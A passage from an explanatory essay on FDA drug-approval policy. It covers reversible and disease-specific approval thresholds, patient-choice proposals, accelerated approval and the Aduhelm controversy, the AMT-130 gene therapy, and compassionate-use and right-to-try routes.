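| Approve, then withdraw if the trial fails | 10,000 years gained | 500 years lost | 3,000 years gained |

Permanent approval is the worst of the three options and reversible approval is the best, although the drug and the patients are the same. At these levels of benefit and harm, permanent approval would make sense only if the drug had more than a 56% chance of working, while the threshold for reversible approval is only 20%.

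However, the advantage of reversible approval depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that regulators will always withdraw a drug that fails, but they have often been slow to do so. In this example, early approval beats waiting only if the chance that a failed drug will be withdrawn is above 75%. The second assumption is that early approval doesn't slow the trial. People who can get a drug from a pharmacy may not want to risk a placebo, and if the trial took four years instead of two, the advantage would disappear.

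The model's other omissions could favor either early approval or waiting. Many diseases have a backlog of patients when a drug first appears, so early approval would help or harm more people than the model assumes. Waiting two years for treatment may do little harm to someone whose disease progresses slowly. Real trials can also produce wrong results. The model leaves out the drug's price unless the regulator counts it as part of the harm.

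### A different threshold for each disease

If the right amount of proof depends on the harm a disease does, it seems odd to accept the same 2.5% chance of a false positive for pancreatic cancer and diabetes. Montazerhodjat and Lo tried to calculate a better figure for each disease by looking for the trial design that would do patients the least expected harm, counting harm from false approvals, false rejections and the trial itself.

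They first put the two mistakes on a common scale. For the harm of a false rejection, they used American data to score how severe each disease was in 2010. They added the number of deaths to the years people had lived with disability (weighted by how bad the disability was), then divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or had died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. For the harm of a false approval, they applied the same formula to injuries from medical treatment, which scored 0.07. On this scale, denying someone with pancreatic cancer a good drug is about ten times as bad as giving them a useless one with side effects. For someone with prostate cancer, denying the good drug is slightly less bad than giving the useless one.

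They also took into account the harm done during the trial. If the drug is useless, everyone in the treatment group risks its side effects for nothing. If it works, each extra patient the trial enrols delays the drug for everyone else. They then chose the trial's size and false-positive rate together.

| Disease | Severity score | Recommended false-positive rate | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
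| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the final version of the analysis, gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. These ranges imply that the FDA requires too much proof for drugs that treat the deadliest diseases and slightly too little for drugs that treat milder ones.

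The direction of this result is convincing, but the figures depend heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo set this chance at 50% for every drug. They report that raising it to 60% would lift the recommended rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely to pass than fail. If the chance is only 10%, the same formulas give a rate of about 4%, close to the FDA's usual 2.5%. A 50% chance is reasonable for an average drug entering Phase 3, but far too high for one that has only just passed Phase 1.

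The result also depends on other assumptions. The calculation uses one figure for side effects, whether the drug is a mild pill or a harsh chemotherapy, and assumes that every ineffective drug causes them. The severity scores are averages for a whole disease, so a man dying of advanced prostate cancer falls under the strict standard for prostate cancer, though his situation is closer to that of a pancreatic cancer patient. The calculation also treats approval as final. If the FDA could reliably withdraw drugs that failed later, it could reasonably be more lenient still.

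The analysis also does not support releasing drugs without a large trial. The test it recommends for pancreatic cancer would enrol more than 2,000 people, about one in eleven of the Americans living with the disease in the 2010 data. That is only about a quarter smaller than a conventional trial with 90% power. The trial has to be large because rejecting an effective drug would do so much harm that Montazerhodjat and Lo's method sets the power at almost 99%. The method is lenient in that it lets the regulator approve a drug on a weaker result from that trial.

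The FDA has moved some way towards this approach. Its June draft allows a false-positive rate above 2.5% in some cases, depending on how serious and rare the disease is, whether other treatments exist and how large a trial is feasible. A separate January 2026 draft covers Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, explains that sponsors could base the test for success on the benefits, the safety risks, the seriousness of the disease and the consequences of a wrong decision.

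Both drafts sensibly require the sponsor to settle the standard with the FDA before the trial. With AMX0035, the agency invited its advisers to consider the severity of ALS only after everyone had seen the results and patients had campaigned for approval. A more lenient standard for ALS, agreed beforehand, would have applied equally to a drug with no campaign behind it. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patient representatives could help set such standards by estimating how bad each kind of mistake would be, with the FDA still making the final decision.

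### Jake Seliger's case for letting patients choose

All these calculations produce one answer for everyone with a disease. Jake Seliger thought that dying people should be able to decide for themselves. Doctors found cancer in his tongue in October 2022, when he was in his late thirties. It came back after surgery and radiation, so surgeons removed his whole tongue in May 2023, but the cancer returned two months later. He then got into a trial of an experimental drug called MCLA-158, which he said had stopped his tumours from growing and kept him alive for at least nine more months. He died before his child was born in October 2024. He and his wife, Bess Stillman, set out the changes they wanted in a memo, *Terminal Patients Need Better Access to Drugs and Clinical Trial Information* (Seliger and Stillman, 2025).

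Seliger believed he might have kept his tongue if he could have taken MCLA-158 when his cancer first returned. The memo says the drug arrests cancer in about 70% of patients, while standard treatment produces a response in 20% to 30%, yet its maker was planning a Phase 3 trial. Seliger thought the FDA was protecting him from a drug that might kill him while leaving him to die of cancer. He and Stillman attribute this caution to fear of a headline like "FDA approves treatment that kills patients".

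One proposal is a provisional market that would open once a drug had passed its first safety studies. It would serve terminally ill people who have no meaningful chance of remission with standard treatment and can't easily join a trial. Their doctors could prescribe the drug alone or in combination with others, and would have to report how they used it and what happened. The FDA could require companies to supply the drug as a condition of continuing towards full approval.

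The argument for letting patients decide which risks to take is hard to dismiss. Adults may refuse treatment that would save their lives, and surgeons may perform dangerous operations on patients who understand the risks. It isn't obvious why a dying person should have less say over taking an unproven drug. Patients also value different things. One may want every possible week with a new baby, while another may want to avoid hospital. *B* and *H* in the earlier calculation therefore differ between patients, and a regulator can only guess at an average.

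Taking an unproven drug can be a reasonable bet. A drug that has just passed Phase 1 has about a 14% chance of eventual approval. If that is roughly the chance that it works, it is worth trying when the possible benefit is more than six times the likely harm. Someone with two months to live might easily decide that a chance at another year or two is worth the risk.

But patients can't choose *p*, and without trials neither they nor their doctors have much idea what it is. A person who believes that a drug has a 70% chance of helping, when the true figure is 7%, has agreed to a different bet from the one they are making. Seliger wanted MCLA-158 partly because of results from earlier participants in its trials. Dying patients also have more to lose than the memo suggests when it says that people like Seliger have "little to lose". The months he gained were plainly precious to him, and a toxic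 drug can take such months away, as happened to two people who took the leukaemia drug SGR-2921.

### What one patient's choice costs others

Those objections might justify better information for patients, but they don't justify a ban. The stronger reply to Seliger and Stillman is that other people bear some of the consequences.

Later patients could be the first to lose, because they need to know whether the drug works. Everyone in the provisional market would take it, many of them in combination with other drugs, so there would be no comparison group. The parallel programme for the AIDS drug ddI had the same problem. Seliger and Stillman's market might also draw people away from trials. They try to prevent this by admitting only people who can't easily join a trial, but the limit is loose. They cite an estimate that only 6.3% of American cancer patients take part in treatment trials, and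 nearly all the others might say joining was too difficult.

The memo makes matters worse by proposing to exclude provisional-market results from a drug's initial application for approval, because companies may worry that deaths among very sick patients would make the drug look dangerous. Yet it also presents those results as one of the main benefits to future patients. The FDA would approve a drug for general use while ignoring what happened to perhaps thousands of people who had already taken it. It would be better to require companies to report every serious side effect, and for the FDA to consider how ill the patients were when interpreting the figures.

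Other people would also share the cost of treatment. Seliger and Stillman say that ordering the FDA to approve these drugs would cost nothing, because the agency already reviews drugs and orders further studies. That may be nearly true of the FDA's own budget, but it leaves out the price of the drugs. About 600,000 Americans die of cancer each year. If one in ten of them took a drug for a year at the price of AMX0035, the drugs would cost about $9.5 billion. If insurers or the government paid, other people would bear the cost through higher premiums, higher taxes or less money for treatments that work. If companies had to give the drugs away, small ones might struggle to make enough of a drug to supply both the provisional market and their trials.

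Earlier sales would attract more investment in cancer drugs, as the memo argues, but they would reward useless drugs as well as good ones. A company whose drug was already selling after Phase 1 would have less reason to find out whether it worked. Seliger and Stillman's rule that companies must keep moving towards full approval would help only if the FDA stopped sales when a company stalled.

The effect on trust is harder to measure. FDA approval is useful because a family doctor can prescribe a new drug without studying its trials. If some approvals meant only that a drug had passed an early safety study, doctors and patients would have to learn which approvals those were. A clear label would help, although a desperate patient may hear "approved" and overlook "provisionally". After several expensive failures, some people might also doubt drugs backed by good evidence.

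None of this means a doctor should have refused Seliger the drug. When one person who can't join a trial takes an experimental treatment, later patients lose almost nothing. The harm to others becomes serious when thousands of people take the drug, when those taking it could have joined a trial instead, or when a company can profit without finishing its tests. The case for patient choice is therefore much stronger for limited access before approval than for open sale.

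Seliger and Stillman's less dramatic proposals would help patients without these drawbacks. When Stillman gave ten doctors a summary of Seliger's case and asked them to search ClinicalTrials.gov, the government's trial website, their lists of top results had no trial in common. One reason is that a search for "tongue cancer" can miss trials listed under "head and neck cancer". The memo recommends standard terms for diseases and entry requirements, up-to-date listings of open places, video appointments across state lines to check eligibility, and treatment at local hospitals. Faster enrolment would get more dying people into trials and produce results sooner. If the two-year trial in the earlier calculation took one year instead, patients would lose half as much by waiting for it.

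## Approving early on an indirect measure: accelerated approval and Aduhelm

Faster enrolment lets a trial start sooner, but a trial that counts deaths or lost abilities still has to wait for them to happen. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can decide sooner because the trial measures something that changes earlier. The agency created this route in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis, and it has brought some very good drugs to patients years earlier. The FDA also used it to approve Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the agency's statisticians and nearly all its outside advisers thought unproven.

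### How the route works

To qualify for accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. A hay fever pill wouldn't qualify, and a cancer drug that was no better than one already on sale usually wouldn't either.

The sponsor then has to prove that the drug changes a surrogate endpoint or an intermediate clinical endpoint. An intermediate endpoint measures something patients can feel, but it can be measured sooner than the outcome that matters most. The FDA first approved natalizumab, the multiple sclerosis drug, because it reduced relapses over one year, before anyone knew whether the effect would last two years.

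Finally, the FDA must judge that the change is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit, such as longer life. The law doesn't define that phrase as a specific probability. Officials consider how well researchers understand the disease, whether patients with better readings tend to do better, and how patients fared in trials of other drugs that changed the same measure. The FDA may accept doubt about whether the surrogate predicts a benefit, but not about whether the drug changes the surrogate.

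After approval, the sponsor must run a confirmatory trial and, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain, send the FDA a progress report every 180 days. The sponsor must also tell doctors on the label that the benefit is still uncertain. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a full one. If it fails, the agency can withdraw the drug, using a faster procedure that Congress added in 2022. Meanwhile the sponsor can sell the drug, which helps small companies that could not otherwise afford a large trial.

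### Why a correlation is not enough

In Alzheimer's disease, amyloid forms clumps, or plaques, between brain cells. The plaques start to build up a decade or more before memory fails, and people with rare mutations that increase amyloid get the disease young. Amyloid is clearly connected with Alzheimer's, but a regulator needs to know whether removing it slows the loss of memory and independence.

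Clearing amyloid plaques might not help patients, even if sicker people have more of them. Amyloid may set off the disease but stop mattering once other damage is under way. Plaques may be a by-product of whatever is killing the cells. Or clearing them may help while the drug does some separate harm that cancels the benefit.

Researchers check whether a surrogate predicts what a drug will do for patients by collecting randomised trials of several drugs and seeing whether patients did best in the trials where the surrogate improved most. Comparing patients within one treatment group is much less informative, because the people whose plaques clear fastest may have had milder disease to begin with. If nobody has tried a drug against a target before, as with some AI-selected targets, researchers have no trials to collect and can justify a surrogate only on biological grounds.

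Many trials had tested amyloid-lowering drugs by early 2021, and the results did not look encouraging. Sarah Ackley and colleagues pooled 14 of these trials in the BMJ and found that lowering amyloid had little or no effect on patients' thinking. One of the earlier drugs, verubecestat, sharply reduced amyloid production, but people with early symptoms who took it did slightly worse than those on placebo.

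### Two trials with different answers

Aduhelm (aducanumab) is an antibody, given by monthly infusion, that clears plaques from the brain. Its sponsor, Biogen, tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which together enrolled 3,285 people with early Alzheimer's. Researchers randomly assigned them to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 78 weeks. The main outcome was the score on an 18-point scale that clinicians use to rate memory, judgment and the ability to manage daily life. Higher scores mean worse disease.

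In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis had found that they were unlikely to succeed. But that analysis used data only up to December 2018, and patients had kept attending appointments since then. When Biogen analysed the fuller data, EMERGE was positive. In October the company announced that it would apply for approval.

| Result at 78 weeks | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
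| Average decline on placebo | 1.74 points | 1.56 points |
| Low dose, compared with placebo | 0.26 points less decline | 0.18 points less decline |
| High dose, compared with placebo | 0.39 points less decline (22%) | 0.03 points more decline (2%) |
| Fall in plaques on the high dose | 71% | 59% |

Only the high-dose result in EMERGE was statistically significant. Biogen attributed the difference between the trials to dosing. At first it had limited the dose for people with APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of side effects. It lifted the limit in 2017, and because EMERGE had recruited more slowly, more patients in that trial received a full course at the highest dose. Biogen reported that the ENGAGE patients who received a full course at that dose also seemed to benefit.

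This explanation may be right, but Biogen came up with it after seeing the results and based it on a selected group of patients. Tristan Massie, the FDA statistician who reviewed the application, thought that ENGAGE contradicted EMERGE and that Biogen needed to run another trial. Averaging the two high-dose results gives a benefit of about 0.18 points. By a rough calculation, a drug with no effect would produce an average at least that far from zero, in either direction, about one time in ten.

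Massie also worried that patients could tell what they were taking. Scans showed brain swelling in about 35% of people on the high dose, compared with 3% on placebo. Most people with swelling had no symptoms, though some had headaches or confusion and a few became seriously ill. Doctors had to order extra scans and sometimes pause treatment, so many patients and families could guess that the patient was on the drug. The scale depends partly on what patients and families report, so those guesses could have affected the scores.

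The plaque results complicated the case for using amyloid as a surrogate. The high dose removed most of the plaques in both trials, but in ENGAGE patients on it did no better than those on placebo. Patients on the low dose in ENGAGE declined slightly less than those on the high dose, even though the low dose removed less amyloid.

### The vote and the switch to amyloid

In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether EMERGE, considered without ENGAGE, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The FDA also asked whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness once the other data were taken into account. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. Officials had told the committee that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate, so its members never voted on whether amyloid was a good enough surrogate.

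In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm anyway, using accelerated approval. It reasoned that the drug cleared amyloid, which was reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, who called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The original label covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. The FDA narrowed the label a month later.

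The committee's complaint was substantive. A surrogate is used to predict how patients will do, but Biogen had already run two large trials to find out, and the results conflicted. The surrogate could not resolve the conflict, because the fall in plaques predicted a benefit in both trials and only one showed it. When Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other experts about accelerated approval, one warning sign that came up was its use as a "salvage option" for a drug that had failed to earn full approval.

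### What patients, Biogen and the FDA each did

The Alzheimer's Association, the largest American patient group for the disease, campaigned for approval. It had taken money from Biogen, though only a very small part of its income came from drug companies. The association acknowledged that the data were uncertain but argued that, without treatment, patients were certain to get worse. This was a fair argument about how much risk patients would accept, but it gave no help in deciding whether to believe EMERGE or ENGAGE. When Biogen announced the price, the association called it unacceptable.

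Biogen found the favourable result and pushed hard for approval. The medical news outlet STAT reported that in May 2019, two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research informally met Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference. Dunn later took part in the AMX0035 decision. A congressional investigation later found that Biogen had accepted the broad original label despite its own concerns about the lack of evidence in later-stage patients.

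The FDA's staff were divided over Aduhelm. Dunn's office spent months working on the data with Biogen, and the two wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. In the spring of 2021, most members of a council of senior officials thought the evidence was too weak for full approval. Richard Pazdur, who ran the agency's cancer centre, then argued for accelerated approval, which was already routine for cancer drugs. Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the drug centre, agreed, but the head of the statistics office did not.

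Two House committees published the findings of that investigation in December 2022. They reported at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year, and found that officials had not properly documented all of them. The agency had reviewed Aduhelm for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after considering it for about three weeks.

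Frequent contact with a sponsor isn't improper in itself, and it can spare patients a long wait for a badly planned trial. The mistake was letting officials who had helped a company build its case play such a large part in judging it. Patients gave the FDA a reason to hurry, but senior officials chose amyloid as the basis for approval and overruled the statisticians.

### The price, Medicare's limits and the end of Aduhelm

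Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. Its internal forecasts, which the House committees obtained, put peak sales as high as $18 billion a year. KFF, a health policy research group, calculated that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would spend about $29 billion a year on the drug if 500,000 people took it. In 2019, Medicare had spent $37 billion on all the drugs it covered in the same way. Medicare raised everyone's monthly premium for 2022 by $21.60 and attributed about half the increase to the possible cost of Aduhelm. Biogen halved the price in January 2022.

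In April 2022 Medicare decided to pay for anti-amyloid antibodies with accelerated approval only when patients received them in a randomised trial. It would pay more widely for antibodies with full approval, as long as doctors recorded how patients did. The Alzheimer's Association objected that Medicare was overruling the FDA and that most patients lived too far from a trial. But Medicare has a separate decision to make, which is whether a treatment is reasonable and necessary for its members, and the FDA doesn't consider price when it approves a drug. Limiting coverage also gave sponsors a strong reason to finish their trials.

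Few people took Aduhelm. Several large hospitals refused to offer it, European regulators recommended against approval, and sales in 2021 came to about $3 million. The FDA had given Biogen until about 2030 to finish the confirmatory trial. In January 2024 the company announced that it was giving up the drug and ending the trial, so nobody is now likely to find out whether Aduhelm works. Biogen said the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness.

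### What later drugs showed about amyloid

Dunn, Cavazzoni and a colleague defended the decision in JAMA Internal Medicine. They argued that Aduhelm had lowered amyloid in every trial, and lowered it more at higher doses, and that Alzheimer's patients had no drug that acted on the underlying disease. Their case looks better now than in 2021, because two other antibodies that clear amyloid plaques have since slowed decline in large randomised trials, though a third did not clearly do so.

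| Drug | People in main trials | Decline avoided on the 18-point scale | Brain swelling on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab (Leqembi) | 1,795 | 0.45 points | 13% |
| Donanemab (Kisunla) | 1,736 | 0.70 points | 24% |
| Gantenerumab | 1,965 in two trials | 0.31 and 0.19 points, neither significant | 25% |

The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 because the drug lowered amyloid. It granted full approval six months later because the drug slowed decline by 27%. If decline is steady, a patient on lecanemab gets as much worse in 18 months as an untreated patient does in about 13. Doctors disagree about whether families would notice that difference, and whether it is worth fortnightly infusions and a small risk of fatal bleeding in the brain.

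By the end of its trials, gantenerumab had removed about as much amyloid as lecanemab had, but its effect on patients was smaller and may have been due to chance. Its defenders say it removed the amyloid too slowly. They may be right, but then a regulator needs to know how quickly a drug must remove amyloid to help patients, as well as whether it removes it.

Researchers still disagree about how good a surrogate amyloid is. Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues looked for published analyses supporting 37 surrogates that the FDA uses outside cancer, and found strong evidence for few of them. The three analyses they found for amyloid conflicted. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval* recounts the exchange that followed. FDA officials replied that they had relied on much more than published analyses, including unpublished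 analyses of their own. Ross answered that they should publish those too, which seems right, because doctors can't judge whether "reasonably likely" is justified without seeing the reasons.

The FDA was therefore partly right about amyloid. Removing plaques can slow the disease a little, and Aduhelm may have had a small benefit too. But in June 2021 officials had the ENGAGE results, and the lecanemab results had not yet come out. They could have told Biogen to run one more trial at the full dose, as Massie recommended.

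### The route's record

Aduhelm was an unusual case. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that half have become full approvals, and that those conversions took a median of 3.2 years. The successes include early HIV drugs and imatinib (Gleevec), which transformed the treatment of one kind of leukaemia. Merck says that accelerated approval brought its cancer drug pembrolizumab (Keytruda) to patients about three years sooner. By one estimate, early access to cancer drugs through this route had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022.

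A 2024 study in JAMA seems to point the other way. Kesselheim, who had resigned over Aduhelm, worked with Ian Liu and Edward Cliff to examine cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, which gave each at least five years of follow-up. They counted each use of a drug as a separate approval. Of the 46 approvals, the FDA had converted 29 to full approval, and sponsors had withdrawn 10. But confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46.

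These findings are compatible because one is about how many drugs extend life and the other is about how much life patients gain. A few very good drugs can account for most of the gain. Suppose that 1,000 patients take each of ten new drugs, and that three of the drugs add a year to each patient's life while seven add nothing. The patients gain 3,000 years of life, an average of 3.6 months each, although most of the drugs didn't help anyone live longer. The published estimate works out at an average of about 3.5 months.

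A drug can also win full approval without being shown to lengthen life. The FDA often accepts a longer time before the cancer grows as evidence of benefit, though this is itself an indirect measure, so more drugs are converted to full approval than are proven to improve survival. Some of the drugs without a proven gain may still prolong life. Their confirmatory trials may not have measured survival or may have been too small to detect a difference. Patients in the comparison group also often take the new drug once their cancer grows, which makes the two groups' survival more alike.

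The conversion rate is a poor measure of how well accelerated approval works, because the FDA could raise it by making confirmatory trials easier to pass. Ravi Parikh, a cancer doctor at Emory University, and a colleague found that sponsors were more likely to finish on time and win full approval when the FDA had asked for less rigorous evidence. Parikh, who has seen early access change many of his patients' lives, would prefer more consistent requirements.

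Doctors don't seem to wait for confirmation. Parikh and colleagues found that, across 29 uses of cancer drugs, the share of patients receiving the drug rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval and by only 1 point after full approval. Most of the patients who will ever get such a drug start it before anyone knows whether it helps, whatever the label says about uncertainty, which makes the choice of surrogate more important.

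### AMT-130: a small trial and an outside comparison

Biogen had large randomised trials but a doubtful surrogate. The difficulty with AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, is the comparison group. Huntington's is an inherited disease that gradually destroys movement, thinking and independence, usually from middle age, and no approved drug slows it. Surgeons inject AMT-130 once, deep into the brain, to reduce production of huntingtin, the protein whose faulty form causes the disease.

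The sponsor, uniQure, measured things that matter to patients, using a composite score for movement, thinking and daily function. In its American study, according to uniQure (2026), researchers randomly assigned 16 people to a low or high dose and 10 to a sham operation without the drug. HDBuzz's *The road ahead for uniQure* (2026) reports no significant difference between the groups after a year, though the groups were very small and the study was mainly meant to test safety. Some of the sham group then had the real treatment. For longer-term results, uniQure compared its patients with similar people in Enroll-HD, a large database of families with Huntington's who are followed over time. In September 2025 the company announced that 12 people on the high dose had declined 75% less over three years than the matched patients.

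The company thought it had the FDA's agreement to this design. HDBuzz's *Full Steam Ahead* (June 2025) reported that uniQure and the FDA were aligned on the next steps towards accelerated approval. In November 2025, before uniQure applied, the agency told it that the data would not be enough, and later recommended a new randomised trial with sham surgery. In March 2026 an unnamed senior official told reporters that AMT-130 had failed and denied that the FDA had gone back on an agreement.

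Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA rejects uniQure Huntington's gene therapy AMT-130, demands randomised trial* (2026) sets out the official's reasons. People in a database don't expect to improve, whereas people who have had brain surgery do. After one year, the outside comparison showed a benefit but the comparison with sham surgery did not. And tominersen, another drug that lowers huntingtin, looked promising in early studies but failed in a placebo-controlled trial in 2021.

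The mismatch at one year is the most serious of these objections. It suggests that part of the apparent benefit may come from the choice of comparison. Matching can balance ages and test scores, but it can't ensure that people in a database are as determined, or as well supported at home, as people who volunteer for brain surgery. The mismatch does not show that AMT-130 is useless, though, because a trial with ten people in the control group could easily miss a real effect. Hope alone also seems unlikely to explain a 75% difference that lasts three years in a disease that steadily gets worse.

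The sham operation also raised real ethical concerns. uniQure's chief medical officer objected to putting people under general anaesthetic for hours for a procedure that could not help them. The FDA official said that the agency wanted only a few nicks in the scalp, with no drilling, under about 30 minutes of anaesthesia. HDBuzz pointed out that people in the sham group might also be unable to try other experimental drugs for several years.

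In June 2026 the FDA reversed its position again and said the three-year data could support an application. Amy Gray, who leads the Huntington's Disease Society of America, welcomed the decision (HDSA, 2026). HDBuzz's *The Other Shoe Drops* (2026) notes that the decision followed a campaign by patients and changes in the agency's leadership, but that nobody outside the agency knows what caused it. BioSpace's *UniQure plans Q3 submission for Huntington's gene therapy after FDA reverses course* reports that several other companies announced better news from the FDA in the weeks after Makary's forced exit. The evidence on AMT-130 had hardly changed between November and June. If the standard depends on who runs the agency, a company can't plan a trial to meet it, and patients can't tell whether a refusal reflects the data.

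New results in September made the evidence less clear. uniQure (2026) reported that with three more patients included, the high-dose group had declined 80% less than the comparison group at three years. Among the 12 patients who had reached four years, the figure was 44%, which was not statistically significant. The company attributed this to the comparison group, which by then was missing 53% of its data. The people who had dropped out had been declining faster than those who stayed, so the group looked healthier than it should have. With an older version of the database, the benefit was 54% and statistically significant.

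uniQure may well be right about the missing patients. But a result that is significant with one version of the comparison group and not with another is weak support for permanent treatment. The treated patients' own scores also worsened, from an average loss of 0.28 points at three years to 0.90 at four, although the earlier figure includes people who had not yet reached the fourth year. Five people on the high dose had serious inflammation of the brain or nervous system, from which they all recovered.

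The FDA accepted the application in November 2026 and is due to decide by 1 May 2027. An advisory committee will examine the data first, according to pharmaphorum's *uniQure set for May FDA verdict on Huntington's gene therapy* (2026). According to secwatch.observer's *FDA accepts uniQure's Huntington's gene therapy BLA, grants Priority Review* (2026), the planned confirmatory trial would randomly assign about 200 people, two-thirds to AMT-130 and one-third to standard care, and compare the groups' ability to work and look after themselves after three years.

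Random assignment would deal with the differences between volunteers and people in a database. But without a sham operation, everyone would know who had received the treatment, and the outcome depends partly on what patients and families report. A large difference in how many people could still work after three years would be convincing even so. If the difference were small, the FDA would still be having much the same argument it is having now, and the people who had received the surgery could not undo it.

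## Giving access before approval: compassionate use, right to try and Montana's clinics

Accelerated approval helps only when a sponsor has enough evidence to apply for it. Most experimental drugs are years from that point, so patients who can't wait and can't get into a trial need another legal way to get these drugs. Americans have three: compassionate use, the federal Right to Try Act of 2018 and, since July 2026, licensed clinics in Montana.

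The federal columns below are based on the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* (2021). The last column is based on the Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) and the Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026), which contains the rules that put the law into effect.

| | Compassionate use | Federal right to try | Montana's clinics |
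|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have the drug | People with a serious disease, no comparable treatment and no way to join a trial | People with a life-threatening disease who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial | Anyone who has evaluated the approved options and has a clinician's recommendation |
| Who must agree | Doctor, sponsor, FDA and an ethics board | Doctor and sponsor | Clinician, sponsor and the clinic's review board |
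| Testing needed first | No fixed minimum | Phase 1, with development still active | Phase 1 |
| What the sponsor may charge | Its direct costs | Its direct costs | Any price |
| Who is liable for harm | Ordinary law applies | The sponsor has no liability, and the doctor has it only for serious misconduct | State law limits patients' right to sue |
| What data exist afterwards | Reports to the FDA on side effects and results | A yearly summary to the FDA | Reports to the state and a yearly public summary |

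Insurers rarely have to pay for treatment under compassionate use, right to try or Montana's clinic system, so the sponsor or the patient usually pays. The sponsor can also refuse to provide the treatment under all three.

A patient may not need any of these routes if AI has matched an existing drug to a new disease. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one purpose, doctors can generally prescribe it for others. The Right to Try Act excludes such drugs for that reason.

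### How a compassionate-use request works

A request for one patient usually goes through six steps:

1. The doctor confirms that no approved treatment would do, that the patient can't join a trial and that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease.
2. The doctor asks the sponsor for the drug. If the sponsor agrees, it gives the FDA permission to consult the confidential data it has already submitted.
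3. The doctor sends the FDA a short form with the patient's history and a treatment plan.
4. The FDA checks that the evidence justifies treating this patient and that doing so won't interfere with the drug's trials.
5. An ethics board reviews the plan, and the patient gives written consent.
6. The doctor treats the patient, reports serious side effects and later sends the FDA a summary of what happened.

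Hospitals have their own guides to the paperwork, such as the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *DRUG Compassionate Use checklist* (2025). In an emergency, the FDA can authorize treatment by telephone and take the form later. A sponsor that expects many requests can ask to treat a group under one plan, as Bristol-Myers did with the AIDS drug ddI.

The FDA approves almost all single-patient requests for compassionate use. FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* reports that the agency approved 17,806 of the 17,964 it received in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, or 99%. The rate was the same in 2010 to 2015, before yearly requests roughly tripled to about 3,600. In that earlier period, the FDA took a median of four days to process non-emergency requests.

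These figures make access look easier than it is, because a request reaches the FDA only after the sponsor has agreed. Companies don't have to publish how many patients they turn away, so nobody can calculate the chance that a patient who asks a company for a drug will get it. The whole wait can also be much longer than four days. *'It will give me time'* (Chau, 2026) describes a Florida woman with pancreatic cancer who waited 62 days to hear that she could have the experimental drug daraxonrasib.

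The FDA's review can make treatment safer even though the agency approves 99% of requests. The agency often knows things about a drug that the patient's doctor doesn't, including unpublished results from trials and from other compassionate-use patients. In 2017 Scott Gottlieb, then the commissioner, told Congress that the FDA changed about one treatment plan in ten to make it safer. The review can, for example, catch a dose that is too high before the patient takes it.

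### Why sponsors refuse

In March 2014 a seven-year-old boy, Josh Hardy, had a viral infection after a bone marrow transplant, and the available drugs weren't working. His doctors wanted to try brincidofovir, an experimental antiviral. The FDA could have permitted it, but the drug's maker, Chimerix, declined. The company had about 55 employees, estimated the cost at around $50,000 a patient, and wanted to spend its money on the trials that might get the drug approved. The family's appeal spread across social media and television. Within days Chimerix and the FDA had set up a small trial with Josh as its first patient, and he recovered from the infection.

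Chimerix's reasons for refusing were common. A small sponsor may have made only enough of a drug for its trials, and it has to pay staff to ship each order and follow each patient. It may also fear a lawsuit, or that patients will take the drug this way instead of joining a trial. Public pressure is a bad way to overcome these objections because it favours families who are good at attracting attention. In 2015 Johnson & Johnson set up a panel under the bioethicist Arthur Caplan to develop a fairer policy for its drugs.

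Sponsors also worry that a very sick patient will die while taking the drug and that the FDA will count the death against the drug. The FDA seldom does this. Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the agency reviewed ten years of requests and found only two drugs whose development it had paused because of side effects in compassionate-use patients. Still, a company with only one drug and enough money for one year may not want to take even that small risk.

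### Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach

Some campaigners thought that patients shouldn't have to ask the FDA at all. They first tried to establish this as a constitutional right.

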